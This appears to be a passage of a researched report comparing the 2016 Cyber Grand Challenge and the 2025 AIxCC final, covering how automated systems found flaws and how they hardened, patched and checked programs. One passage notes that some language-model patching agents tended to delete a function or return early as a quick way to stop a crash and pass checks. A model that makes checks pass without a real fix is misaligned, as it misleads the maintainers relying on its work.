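| Found by plain fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by competing systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Plain fuzzing matched or beat five of the seven complete systems in the number of flaws found. Kim and colleagues list 43 flaws found by Team Atlanta, 41 by 42-b3yond-6ug, 34 by Theori and at most 28 by any other team. Its task was easier, however, because the researchers ran plain fuzzing only on harnesses known to reach a planted flaw. It also did not have to run unattended for six days, which several systems failed to do.

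The gap between C and Java is partly due to how the contest was set up. Wireshark, systemd and the network proxy shadowsocks contained 21 of the 40 C flaws, and the organizers' notes indicate that they chose these projects to test patching and the sorting of duplicates rather than discovery. Java inputs often must follow more complicated rules, as in XML, but the default seeds for the Java projects were also worse. Better seeds might have raised the Java figure even without a language model.

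### What the language models added

Six systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit most of this advantage to language models. Their best evidence is that Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain relied mainly on basic fuzzing and language models, yet each found several of these flaws.

Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in delta scans, where the system knew which lines had changed. The changes containing planted flaws ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, short enough for a model to examine closely. Directed fuzzing, an older way to use such information, steers a fuzzer toward chosen code. The two teams that used it, Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug, found no flaws in delta scans that the teams without it had missed. The models therefore seem to have been more useful than directed fuzzing here. But these results are mainly evidence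 about checking small, recent changes, and weaker evidence about finding old flaws in an entire codebase.

The results of 42-b3yond-6ug make the language models' contribution harder to judge. The team's system relied on fuzzing and used language models mainly to write seeds. The team spent about $1,100 on models, compared with Team Atlanta's $29,400, but earned the second-highest score for discovery, 70.1 points to Team Atlanta's 79.6. Its system was also one of the six that found at least seven flaws that plain fuzzing could not find. The team could have found those flaws with a few cheap, well-chosen seeds, or with its additional fuzzers and the inputs it had collected in advance.

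An ablation study could settle this by removing one component at a time and measuring how many flaws the system still finds. Zhang and colleagues did not run one because of the cost of running such large and different systems under the same conditions. The contest's logs cannot replace such a study because the organizers designed them to monitor and score the systems, not to explain how each one reached a result.

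The researchers also had to estimate a fair fuzzing budget, and 16 cores may have been too few. Kim and colleagues planned to use about 3,000 cores for each delta scan. Divided among curl's 17 harnesses, that would be about 176 each, although the same cores also had to run Team Atlanta's other tools. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs, a different fuzzer or the teams' private seed collections might have found more. But the fuzzer probably looked stronger than it would have been in the contest, because the researchers pointed it at the right harness and combined three runs.

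The experiment shows that language models probably helped, especially with Java and with recent changes, but not how many of the 22 flaws the systems would have missed without them.

### Flaws without proofs

Seven of the planted flaws were not found by plain fuzzing or any competing system. Two of these were in C code, both in curl. Triggering one required reversing a series of bit operations, while the other required an input that was correct after AES encryption and Base64 encoding. Zhang and colleagues found that language models' errors accumulated over these steps, and they suggest giving the models tools to check their intermediate results.

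The Java failures had a different cause. One harness for the PDF library PDFBox could reach four flaws that made the program run until it timed out and two that exhausted its memory. The timeouts produced nearly identical error reports, so the systems tended to treat separate flaws as duplicates. One timeout was so easy to trigger that fuzzers kept hitting it and never reached two of the flaws behind it. Temporarily patching that timeout could have let them reach those two, but no system tried this.

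The systems also missed flaws that plain fuzzing could find. One flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run with the same input. The organizers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some systems tested theirs only once and discarded a valid proof. Detecting a flaw in the video decoder dav1d required a sanitizer for integer overflows. Several teams had included it, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly. In shadowsocks, five overflows in the same function differed only by line number, and some systems merged them into one.

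These mistakes affected repair because most patching tools used the proof twice. They used the crash report to help locate the fault, then reran the input to check that the patch worked. Without a proof, patching usually did not start. Zhang and colleagues identified nine flaws that simple patching agents could fix when given a proof but that no competing system patched, and they list missing proofs among the likely reasons. Three teams allowed patches without a proof, but they limited the number or delayed submission because they had no triggering input to test the patches against.

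## How the 2016 systems patched programs, and what the patches cost

A programmer with the source code could repair the greeting program by adding one line. The 2016 systems had only the machine code, so they first had to work out how a program was built. A mistake at that stage could break functions unrelated to the flaw, and even a correct patch could make the program too slow.

### Changing a program without its source code

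A compiler turns source code into bytes and discards most of what a programmer would want to know. The binary of the greeting program contains an instruction that reserves some memory and another that passes an address in that memory to a copying routine, but it has no variable called `name` and no record that the variable holds 16 bytes. A patching tool has to work out which bytes are instructions and which are data, where each function begins and ends, and which pieces of code can follow which.

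The patching system then has to make room for the new code. Machine code refers to other parts of the program by numerical address, so adding a few bytes in the middle shifts everything after them and makes many of those addresses wrong. Phrack describes Mechanical Phish's two methods of dealing with this.

The simpler method, detouring, overwrites the code at the chosen point with a jump to a new area of the program. That area contains the instructions the jump displaced, followed by the added check and a jump back. Because the rest of the original code stays in place, this method broke programs slightly less often. However, it made them larger, and it slowed them down because the processor kept jumping to distant code. When a block of code was too short to hold a jump, the tool had to leave out that change and any others that depended on it.

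The other method, reassembly, converts the whole program into assembly language, a readable form of machine code, and replaces addresses with labels. The tool inserts its changes, and an ordinary assembler calculates the new addresses. The patched program runs faster than it would with detouring, but the tool has to identify which numbers in the program are addresses. If it mistakes an address for an ordinary number, the patched program will look in the wrong place, and the reverse mistake may change a value the program needs. Mechanical Phish used reassembly first and kept detouring as a fallback.

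In the qualifier, Trail of Bits translated programs more thoroughly. Its tool, mcsema, converted machine code into the intermediate language of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. The company could then use LLVM's existing analyses to track memory and optimize the program before turning it back into machine code. This approach gave the company much more control over the program, but an error in translating any instruction could change what the program did.

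### Hardening a whole program or fixing one flaw

General hardening adds protections that make whole classes of flaws harder to exploit, so the system does not need to know where a flaw is. One of Mechanical Phish's protections would work like this on the greeting program:

1. The program picks a secret random number when it starts.
2. Each time it calls the greeting function, it saves the address to return to afterwards. The added code scrambles this address with the secret number.
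3. A 200-letter name overwrites the scrambled address with one that the attacker chose.
4. Before the function returns, the added code unscrambles whatever address it finds. This turns the attacker's address into an unpredictable one, and the program most likely crashes.

The attacker can no longer choose where the program goes next, but the overflow is still there. The final's rules did not count a crash without that control as a successful attack, but on a real server anyone could still use the flaw to crash the program. An overflow could also change another variable stored beside the name, and the Phrack article acknowledges that none of Mechanical Phish's protections in the final could stop this.

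This protection could also break a program if the tool missed one of the places where a function returns, because the program would then jump to a scrambled address. Mechanical Phish therefore left functions unprotected when it could not reliably identify where they began and ended. To make the patch faster, it also skipped functions called from more than five others, on the assumption that these were standard utilities and unlikely to contain flaws.

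Mechanical Phish's other protections included shifting the memory layout by a random amount, clearing variables that a function might read before setting them, and checking the destinations of some jumps. Another blocked the patched program from sending any four consecutive bytes of the contest's secret data. This worked because the organizers always put that data at the same known address, but real programs do not store secrets that way.

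A targeted fix for the greeting program would add the missing length check. To write it, a system would have to find the faulty copy operation, infer the 16-byte limit from the surrounding instructions and decide what to do with longer names. A 200-letter name would typically crash the program when the function returns, after the faulty copy has finished, so the crash location would be the wrong place to add the check.

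Shellphish's targeted patches for the qualifier prevented crashes without attempting this kind of repair. Its tool CGrex found the instruction that crashed and added a check on the memory that instruction was about to use. If the memory was inaccessible, the program exited normally instead of crashing. CGrex repeated this until none of the known proofs caused a crash. That was enough in the qualifier, where a proof had to crash the program, but an attacker who supplied the address of accessible memory would have passed the check.

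Phrack reports that at least one other qualifying team replaced the crashing instruction with an exit. The patched program then stops whenever it reaches that point, even on harmless input. A patch to a single instruction can therefore do more damage than general hardening.

The three top finalists balanced the two approaches differently. Mechanical Phish used only general hardening in the final. Its builders had planned targeted patches, but they lacked the people to finish them and worried about replacing the same program too many times. Xandra combined hardening with narrow patches. *Xandra* (Nguyen-Tuong 2018) reports that the system placed first of the seven finalists in security, second in availability and fourth in proving flaws. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* likewise calls its defense and availability good and its offense average. This suggests that Xandra's combination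 worked well, but the rankings don't show how much the narrow patches contributed, as opposed to the hardening or the timing of its replacements.

According to a student paper by Musca, Mayhem used two patching methods: hot-patching, which usually means changing selected places in existing code, and recompilation, which rebuilds the program. Brumley (2018), one of Mayhem's creators, writes that the builders of these systems also had to program them not to install patches that hurt performance or caused regressions. According to Phrack, Mayhem patched only 10 programs, partly because a fault left it idle for much of the second half of the contest.

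### How the contest software hid the cost of hardening

Hardening slows a program whenever the added code runs. Mechanical Phish made up for this by optimizing the rest of the program. Most of the contest programs were compiled without optimization, so they contained many unnecessary instructions. Phrack reports that removing some of these often brought the net slowdown to zero.

Teams could save more by deleting the padding that the organizers had added. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) explains that every program contained the same PDF file and code that read all of it at startup. A few programs also used data from the PDF for other purposes, so deleting it carelessly would have broken them. Price and colleagues found that many replacement binaries used considerably less memory or processor time than the originals, even with the added protections.

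Such easy savings are rare in real software, because developers normally release optimized programs and don't pad them to give a patching tool room to work. Shellphish also found in its own tests that heavily optimized programs were much harder to patch without breaking them. The low overhead in 2016 is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would patch ordinary software safely or with little overhead.

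### Why Trail of Bits placed ninth with 94 rewritten programs

Trail of Bits rewrote 94 of the 131 programs in the 2015 qualifier but placed ninth, two places short of the final. Its patches made a program exit gracefully when it was about to make an invalid memory access. The company built a general version, which checked every access not shown to be safe, and a targeted version, which checked only the access behind a known flaw and others near it. The targeted version ran slightly faster, but Trail of Bits chose the general one because it also blocked flaws the company's system had not found.

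The patches protected the programs fairly well. Trail of Bits ranked fourth for security, but many of its patches damaged the programs' functions:

| Result of the patch | Programs | Share of the 94 |
|---|---|---|
| All tested functions worked | 56 | 60% |
| Some functions worked | 30 | 32% |
| The program did not work | 8 | 9% |

The company suspected errors in mcsema but had not yet confirmed them. Its system still ranked fifth among the top ten entrants by number of patched programs that fully worked, so other strong systems had similar trouble.

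Trail of Bits blamed its ninth place on the slowness of its patched programs. In the official measurements, they had a median processor overhead of 76%, far above the 10% that the rules allowed without penalty. The company's own measurements had shown only 33% for its slowest patching method, and had put memory overhead at 69%, when the official figure was 28%. Misled by these numbers, the developers reduced memory use in ways that made the programs even slower.

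Entrants could get official measurements at two practice events, in December 2014 and April 2015. Trail of Bits did not have its patching fully working until after the second event. By its own measurements, it scored 106, which would have placed it second, but its official score was 21.36.

Shellphish's qualifying result shows how much the speed of patched programs mattered. Shellphish crashed 42 programs and prevented crashes in 49, while Trail of Bits found flaws in 65 and rewrote 94. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues credit their team's place in the final partly to the relatively high performance of its patches. They say one of the teams that crashed the most programs failed to qualify because its patches performed poorly, a description that fits Trail of Bits.

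The company believed it could have fixed the slowness if it had known about it. The loss of function is more worrying for unsupervised repair. The company's system did well at stopping attacks, but 40 percent of the programs it patched lost at least some function.

### How much damage the replacements did in the final

Nobody appears to have published an overall rate of damaged replacement binaries for the 2016 final. Price and colleagues describe only individual cases. Outsiders also could not repeat the performance measurements, because the scoring code was missing from the public release. Stortz complained about this in April 2017, and Chris Eagle, one of the organizers, confirmed it in a message quoted in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Manouchehri, 2017).

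The best partial figures come from Mechanical Phish. According to Phrack, it withdrew the patches for 17 of the 78 programs it had hardened (22%), ten because they broke the program and seven because they made it too slow. Before the final, the team had expected fewer than 2% to fail, based on tests with older contest programs compiled in many different ways. It therefore dropped nearly all testing during play. The system checked only that a patched program did not crash on a few fixed inputs, so it would have accepted one that ran but gave wrong output.

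The 22% figure probably excludes smaller losses, because Mechanical Phish was set to withdraw a patch only when its score fell below a threshold, about 85% for performance according to Phrack. But some withdrawals may have been unnecessary, because the measurements varied even before anyone could have patched a program. In a program's first round, average availability ranged from 0.982 for Mechanical Phish to 0.9985 for CSDS, another finalist.

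One patch seems to have affected many other programs. After Mechanical Phish patched a program in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped sharply, and it withdrew all its patches. By fuzyll's figures, it scored 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 points in the next three rounds, while an entrant that did nothing would have scored 2,900 in each.

Phrack describes this as interference between the organizers' measurements. Price and colleagues don't name the team, but they describe what is probably the same incident and call it self-inflicted. They say one service used so much processor time that it slowed down healthy services on the same machine. If they are right, testing each patch separately would not have revealed the full damage.

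Systems other than Mechanical Phish were also affected. Price and colleagues report that at least two teams seriously slowed their own services with flawed replacements. Another unnamed team left replacements in service after the organizers' feedback had listed their availability as zero. DeepRed's system, Rubeus, scored only 744 points in round 27, when doing nothing would have earned 2,800. A faulty patch could explain the low score, but the score alone does not establish the cause.

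In addition to this damage, every replacement, even a perfect one, caused a round of downtime. Mechanical Phish made 107 submissions, some of them accidental repeats caused by a bug, and lost about 17,000 points to the downtime that followed. The effect was already visible in round 2, when it scored 850 points, compared with 2,600 for doing nothing. In round 4, its score was back up to 2,557.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of the lasting loss from patching. The organizers scored 1,422 program-rounds (one program in one round). At 200 points each, a team with perfect availability would have earned 284,400 points before any attacks. Mechanical Phish lost up to 6,800 points because rivals broke into its programs in 68 program-rounds, and it gained up to 13,400 from its own 402 successful attacks. With perfect availability, it should therefore have scored about 291,000. It scored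 254,452, about 36,500 points less.

That leaves about 36,500 points that Mechanical Phish lost through reduced availability. Downtime after patches accounts for 17,000 of them. Broken and slow programs account for at most the other 19,500 or so, nearly 7% of what it could have earned, because that remainder also includes the effects of uneven measurements and possibly some downtime from withdrawing patches. Mechanical Phish therefore probably lost about as many points to total downtime as to broken and slow programs, or more.

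Mechanical Phish patched almost everything once. The team also estimated that it would have scored higher if it had never patched anything, finishing second with 267,065 points.

### Why most teams avoided network filters

A system could also defend a service with a network filter, which blocks incoming messages that match a rule. A filter for the greeting program might block any message that starts with HELO and is longer than 19 characters. That would stop the overflow without changing the program, so there would be no risk of breaking its machine code.

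However, changing a filter took the service down for one round, just as replacing the program did. The organizers also counted the delay a filter added, which teams had no way to measure before the final. According to Phrack, a filter for one service could slow down others. Some teams told Price and colleagues in interviews after the event that they had avoided filters because they could not predict the penalty.

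All but two teams avoided using filters. The two were probably DeepRed and TECHx, since MIT Lincoln Laboratory's record of one round lists both as changing their filters for the same program. Both also replaced the program itself in that round, which would have let them make both changes for one round of downtime.

The filters were simple. Price and colleagues report that the filters cut off connections carrying data that looked like a reference to the contest's secret data. A message in the mailing-list thread *DARPA CGC Recap* describes one that stopped an attack by blocking the first few bytes of the secret data's address. An attacker could probably have avoided such a rule by disguising the address, and the rule would also have blocked a harmless message that happened to contain the same bytes.

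The organizers measured elapsed time because they expected teams to rely too much on filters. They later advised other contest designers against that measurement, because small variations distort the results for services that finish quickly. The lack of filters in 2016 was therefore mainly a result of the scoring and is weak evidence of how useful filters are.

### What an entrant that did nothing would have scored

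These costs can be compared with the do-nothing baseline, which fuzyll calculated by running a short program over the organizers' score files round by round. If any team had successfully attacked a program during a round, fuzyll assumed that the same attack would have worked on the idle entrant and gave it 100 points for that program. Otherwise it received 200. The idle entrant never replaced a program, so its availability was always perfect.

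The total was 258,500 points, enough for third place, out of a possible 568,800. Even Mayhem earned only 47% of the maximum.

| | Program-rounds in which rivals broke in | Successful attacks on rivals | Points lost through availability (estimate) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 160 | 187 | 4,600 | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 61 | 214 | 23,400 | 262,036 |
| Do-nothing baseline | 259 | 0 | 0 (assumed) | 258,500 |
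| Mechanical Phish | 68 | 402 | 36,500 | 254,452 |

The attack counts for the three real systems come from Phrack, and the 259 follows from fuzyll's total. The availability losses come from the same rough calculation as before and include downtime. Mayhem suffered far more successful attacks than the other two systems and made the fewest, but it still won because it lost so little availability. A critic in *CGC Wrapup Video*, another mailing-list thread, complained that performance counted for so much in the scores that they hid what people most needed to know about the systems.

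fuzyll gives two caveats about the baseline. The calculation relies on the organizers' scores for each round, which fuzyll could not fully check. It may also miss attacks that failed because every rival had already patched the program but would have worked on an unpatched one. That would make the baseline too high. To find out, someone would have to run all the submitted attacks again.

Mayhem's long idle period is a partial check on both. From round 50 to the end, Mayhem scored 125,028 points and the baseline 125,300. The two scores were identical in every round from 71 to 94. The baseline therefore closely matches what a real, mostly inactive entrant earned. Mayhem also gave rivals a largely unpatched target during that time, so the later rounds are probably missing few attacks that would have worked on an idle entrant.

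Shellphish's own estimate was 255,678, which would also have placed third. Shellphish assumed that an attack that had worked once would keep working for as long as the program stayed in play, while fuzyll counted only the rounds in which an attack succeeded.

According to fuzyll, the idle entrant did well because the problem was hard and the real systems were incomplete, not because the game was badly designed. On this view, DARPA wanted machines that understood a flaw well enough to both prove it and patch it, and the rules rewarded systems that could do both, but the real entrants seldom did.

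This is partly right, because an attack succeeded in only 18% of program-rounds, although every program had at least one flaw. If the systems had broken into every program in every round, the idle entrant would have earned 142,200 points. But the scoring rules also mattered, since the idle entrant would have scored zero under the qualifier's formula.

The baseline also leaves open the possibility that the patches prevented some break-ins. Mechanical Phish patched almost every program, while Mayhem patched ten, and rivals broke into Mechanical Phish's programs in 92 fewer program-rounds than Mayhem's. If patching explains the whole difference, it saved Mechanical Phish about 9,200 points, little more than half of what the system lost to downtime.

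## How the 2025 systems wrote and tested patches

The 2025 systems received source code, so they could add a missing check directly instead of taking a binary apart and rebuilding it. The hard part was deciding what to change and determining, without human review, whether the change was correct.

Zhang and colleagues found that all seven systems follow the same basic procedure. Each works out why the program crashed (in some, this is not a separate step), writes a change and tests it. It repeats this until a change passes, then removes duplicates and submits the patch.

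### One planted flaw from crash to submission

One of the planted flaws in shadowsocks shows how this works. The program has a function that reads JSON, a common text format for data, in which a value can be the word `true`. In simplified form, the faulty code was:

```c
/* p points at the letter t; end marks the end of the input */
if (end - p < 3 || p[1] != 'r' || p[2] != 'u' || p[3] != 'e')
    goto error;
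```

The word "true" has four letters, but the code only checks that three characters of input are left. If the input ends in "tru", the program reads one byte too far. Changing the 3 to a 4 in that check fixes the bug.

Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHISLAND*, reproduce the patch that Team Atlanta's system wrote for this flaw. PatchIsland is the part of the team's system, Atlantis, that repairs vulnerabilities. It handles a flaw like this one as follows:

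1. Ordinary code passes on the input that caused the crash, along with the names of the project, harness and sanitizer. Running the input again produces a crash report with the type of error, the function and the line.
2. Ordinary code tries the same input on the versions of the program that the system has already patched. If an earlier patch stops the crash, the system treats the new crash as a duplicate and does nothing more.
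3. A language model reads the crash report and looks for the root cause. In this case the faulty comparison is on the line where the program failed, but the two are often far apart.
4. The model chooses which code it needs to see, such as the definition of a function, and ordinary search tools fetch it.
5. The model writes replacement lines. Ordinary code turns them into a diff, the standard format for a change to source code.
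6. Ordinary code builds the changed program, reruns the proof and runs the project's own tests if it can. If anything fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.
7. Ordinary code looks for duplicates again, because the system works on several crashes at once and may have fixed this one in the meantime. If the new patch also stops every crash that an older patch was for, it replaces the older patch.
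8. Ordinary code repeats the build and the proof, and confirms that the patch changes only source files and leaves the harness alone. A small machine-learning tool from the organizers identifies the file types. The system then submits the patch.

In this design, language models diagnose the flaw and write the fix, but fixed rules decide whether to submit it.

The finished patch fixed three planted flaws. Besides the first flaw, it corrected the same mistake in the function's checks for the words `false` and `null`, although the system had no proof for either.

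Looking for duplicates saved a lot of work. According to Kim and colleagues' report on Atlantis, 117 proofs reached the patching system, which reduced them to 47 before writing any patches and removed two more afterwards. The method assumes that the earlier patch is correct. In the greeting program, a patch that discarded every message starting with HELO would stop any crash such a message could cause, so the system would dismiss a second, unrelated flaw triggered by those messages as a duplicate. This does not seem to have happened in the final. In their study of PatchIsland, Kim and colleagues found three proofs that the system had dismissed because of incorrect patches, but all three were duplicates anyway.

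Most of the waiting was for language models and builds. The contest's projects took between 16 seconds and about eight minutes to build, and every attempted patch needed a new build. Team Atlanta reused results from earlier builds, which cut build times for C projects by 55% on average in its tests. It also limited the system to 30 minutes per flaw so it could keep up with dozens of challenges. For one flaw in Wireshark, building the program used up most of that time, and the system never finished a patch, even though one of its agents could fix the flaw in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests.

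### How the finalists organized their patching agents

Team Atlanta used eight patching agents, six of its own plus the open-source tools Aider and SWE-agent. Kim and colleagues say the team used so many because no agent was best on every flaw, and because the others could keep working if one failed for a technical reason.

The agents differed in how they divided the task. MultiRetrieval is a single agent that alternates between reading code, writing patches and testing them. It sometimes reached the limit on how much text it could process before it had a working patch, so the team built Prism, which splits the job among groups of agents for analysis, patching and evaluation. The groups pass each other short reports instead of everything they have read. Another agent used a model trained in-house by the team to choose which code to read.

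The team built Vincent, another of its agents, in response to a failure during development. The web server nginx had a flaw triggered by requests with three headers named Prefer, although nginx allows only one. nginx reserved memory for the first header, released it on reaching the next, and then released it again. The team's agents kept writing patches that cleared the pointer to the released memory but still let nginx accept the malformed request. The intended fix also rejected the request.

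Vincent therefore has the model first list properties that the program should keep and then write a patch. For nginx, one property was that the server must either reject an invalid header with an error or log the problem and carry on. This rules out a patch that does neither, but it permits one that only logs the problem, so a property written by a model can be looser than the fix the program needs.

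PatchIsland ran four groups of agents in parallel and took the first patch that passed its checks. Team Atlanta considered having a model compare the candidates, but waiting for all of them would have lost points and could have stalled the system if one group stopped responding. Taking the first patch favors fast, careless agents, and some of the team's agents tended to delete a function or return from it early because that was a quick way to stop a crash. Each group therefore tried its more reliable agents first.

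Kim and colleagues later tested five of the team's own agents, five times each, on 92 planted flaws from the organizers' public dataset. The best two, MultiRetrieval and Prism, each produced a passing patch for 84 flaws. Together, the five agents patched 87, only three more than the best agent alone managed with repeated attempts. PatchIsland as a whole also patched 84, and its preferred agents supplied 91% of those patches. These results count patches that passed automatic checks, and such patches can still be wrong. Reliability is probably the stronger reason to use several agents. During the final, one agent could not start a tool it needed and another reached limits on its language model use, but other agents still produced patches.

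The researchers also ran the patching parts of Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems on the same flaws. One patched 57 and the other 16, but the paper's text and results table conflict on which was which. Both patchers ran outside the systems they were built for, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, took a more controlled approach. Zhang and colleagues describe four agents that work in a fixed order: one finds the root cause, one plans the fix, one writes it, and one studies any failure and advises the others. Trail of Bits explains in its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* that mostly fixed code passes data between the agents, while language models decide how to recover from errors. To write a patch, the model returns a piece of the old code and its replacement.

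The company avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it believed mid-tier models would be enough if the task was well divided. It still spent more on models than any team except Team Atlanta. The talk names OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the patcher's preferred model, but nearly all of the $21,100 the team spent on models in the final went to Anthropic. Either other parts of Buttercup accounted for most of the spending, or the patcher often used a different model.

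According to Trail of Bits (2025), Buttercup submitted the longest patch in the contest, at more than 300 lines, and also scored with a one-line patch. The company sees the long patch as evidence that the system understood complex code, but length alone is weak evidence of that. A maintainer would also need much more time to check the long patch than the one-line patch.

Theori gave its agents more freedom. In its system, RoboDuck, the main agent writes patches and can ask another agent about the code. For shadowsocks, it might ask where the program sets the end of the input. The other agent searches the source and returns an answer, so the main agent doesn't have to fit every searched file into its limited context window. Team Atlanta's ClaudeLike agent delegates searches for the same reason, and its helper can read files but not change them. But a wrong answer from a helper can mislead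 the agent that writes the patch.

Shellphish built two patchers. One is an agent that explores the code freely. The other uses conventional program analysis to narrow down where the fault is, then prompts a language model to write a small patch in one attempt. The analysis combines warnings from other tools, crash reports, and differences between crashing and normal runs, and ranks the likely causes by weighted votes.

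Unlike Team Atlanta, Shellphish kept every patch that passed. It waited at least an hour so that more proofs could arrive, then ranked the patches by how many proofs each one stopped. Challenges in the final lasted six or twelve hours, so an hour's delay lowered a patch's score by a quarter to half a point out of six.

The other three finalists each relied on one basic design:

- All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain wrote 23 strategies, which gave the model different amounts of code and different background knowledge.
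- 42-b3yond-6ug varied the contents of the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, in 16 combinations.
- Lacrosse started with cheap models and moved to expensive ones if they failed.

### What the extra checks could catch

Most teams added checks beyond the build, the proof and the project's tests, but one team left out a basic check. In this table, "Fuzzing Brain" is short for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain.

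| Team | Proofs tried while writing | Proofs tried before submission | Project tests | Model judges the patch | Fuzzing of the patched program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | One | All | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trail of Bits | Up to 15 per sanitizer | Up to 15 per sanitizer | Yes | No | No |
| Theori | All | All | Yes | No | No |
| Fuzzing Brain | One | Up to 5 | Yes | Only without a proof | 25 seconds, only without a proof |
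| Shellphish | Up to 20 per flaw | Up to 20 per flaw | Yes | Yes | 5 minutes |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | All | All | No | No | No |
| Lacrosse | One | One | Yes | No | No |

Testing a patch against several proofs of the same flaw catches incomplete fixes, such as the greeting patch that refuses only names over 100 letters. Team Atlanta and Fuzzing Brain used one proof while writing a patch, to keep each attempt short, and tried more before submitting it. Several proofs can also help a system diagnose a flaw, because it can look for what the different crashes have in common. Trail of Bits, Theori and Shellphish used them this way.

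A language model that checks the patch is meant to catch fixes that stop the crash without repairing the fault, or that break something else, such as the greeting patch that discards every message starting with HELO. But because the checker is also a language model, it may make the same mistake about the code as the model that wrote the patch.

Fuzzing the patched program looks for inputs that still crash it, including untried ones. It can expose an incomplete fix or a new flaw, but not lost functionality, since a program that ignores its input rarely crashes. Shellphish also fuzzed for only five minutes, whereas Zhang and colleagues fuzzed for up to six hours per harness in their experiment and still missed 29 of the 63 planted flaws.

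42-b3yond-6ug skipped the project's tests, so its system could not tell whether a patch had broken anything those tests covered. The contest's scoring penalized this only lightly, but a maintainer who received the patch directly would have had to find any damage.

Zhang and colleagues observe that the more accurate systems tested patches against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model reflect on failures. This is weak evidence that the checks improved accuracy, because Theori and Fuzzing Brain also tested patches against several proofs before submitting them and had the lowest patch accuracy. No one has run an ablation study of the checks.

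Four teams also used their proofs to avoid submitting several patches for one flaw. Suppose a system has proofs A, B and C. One patch stops A and B, another stops B and C, and a later one stops all three. Submitting only the later patch avoids a penalty for duplicates. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Shellphish repeated this selection whenever a new proof arrived, while 42-b3yond-6ug did it once an hour. Trail of Bits and Shellphish reconsidered all their proofs each time, which could produce a better selection but could also lead a system to submit another patch for a flaw it had already fixed.

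### Patches without a proof

Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse also let their systems patch suspected flaws that the systems had not managed to trigger. Some flaws are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger, for example because the input has to be correctly encrypted.

The risk is greater for a patch written without a proof, because the system has no crash report or crashing input to rerun, and the suspected flaw may not exist. A patch that changes nothing important can still build and pass the project's tests, so passing these checks doesn't show that it is a real fix. Fuzzing Brain therefore used its model judge and its 25 seconds of fuzzing only on patches without a proof.

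All three teams limited how many of these patches a system could submit per challenge, and made it wait:

| Team | When it could submit a patch without a proof | Most the patch could then earn, out of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Theori | After at least 45 minutes, depending on how well its patches with proofs had done | 5.6 to 5.8 |
| Fuzzing Brain | After half the time allowed | 4.5 |
| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline | 3.1 to 3.3 |

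Theori's system timed its submission of patches without proofs according to the scoring rules and the deadlines of six and twelve hours. Waiting gave it time to find a proof, which would let it test the patch properly. If it found a proof after submitting the patch, it linked the two as a bundle, which could earn extra points.

The other four teams required a proof before writing a patch. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) calls this the conservative strategy and lists the company's own system alongside those of Shellphish and Team Atlanta.

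The results do not show which policy was better. Theori and Fuzzing Brain had low accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues trace most of the two teams' wrong submissions to bursts on one or two challenges. They suspect that the systems were writing patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates, which could happen with or without proofs. The systems also submitted three bundles that paired a patch with another tool's warning and included no proof. Theori's was correct and Fuzzing Brain's two were wrong, but three cases are too few to judge the method.

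Requiring a proof also did not stop systems from fixing flaws they had not proved. In shadowsocks, three systems patched overflows they had not proved, and two of the three normally required a proof. All five planted overflows there followed the same pattern, so a system that had proved one could recognize the others and fix them in the same patch. This is safer than patching on suspicion alone, because at least one crash has confirmed that the pattern is a real flaw, but the system still has no input for testing the other changes.

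## How many of the 2025 patches were wrong, and in what ways

Under the contest's scoring, 103 of the 202 patches that counted toward accuracy in the 2025 final were wrong. Zhang and colleagues report each team's number of counted patches and its patch accuracy, the share scored as correct. The other two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Team | Patches counted | Correct patches | Patch accuracy | Flaws proved |
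|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | 43 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | 34 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | 28 |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% | 28 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | 41 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 1 |

Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted 89 of the 103 wrong patches. The other five teams together submitted 79 patches, of which 14 (18%) were wrong even though they had passed the systems' own checks.

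### Why Theori and Fuzzing Brain scored so low

Most of the two teams' wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was poor removal of duplicates. Suppose a fuzzer finds 20 inputs that crash the greeting program through the same overflow. If the system treats them as 20 different flaws, it starts 20 patching jobs in parallel and submits 20 versions of the same length check. Normally only the last would count as accurate, so the system's patch accuracy on that challenge would be 5% even though it fixed the flaw.

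The published counts are supposed to exclude duplicate patches. But if the researchers are right that poor removal of duplicates lowered accuracy, the counts must still include some.

The differences between teams fit this explanation. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug all calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop their proofs, and their accuracy ranged from 75% to 100%, compared with 23% to 33% for Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, which did not. However, those three were also the only teams that patched suspected flaws without a proof, so it is impossible to tell from the totals which of the two practices lowered accuracy more.

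A system could change its bundles freely until the deadline, so its final bundles indicate which patches it had settled on. Theori's system submitted 19 bundles, all containing a patch, and 17 were correct. Most of its 43 wrong patches were therefore probably not its final choices. Fuzzing Brain got only 8 of 13 bundles right, which suggests that its patches really were worse. Across all the teams, 8 of 99 bundles were wrong, seven of them because the patch had failed.

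The systems were probably worse at patching than this evidence suggests. They could leave doubtful patches out of their bundles, and DARPA let them check the status of each submission on the organizers' server, which may have helped them drop the failures.

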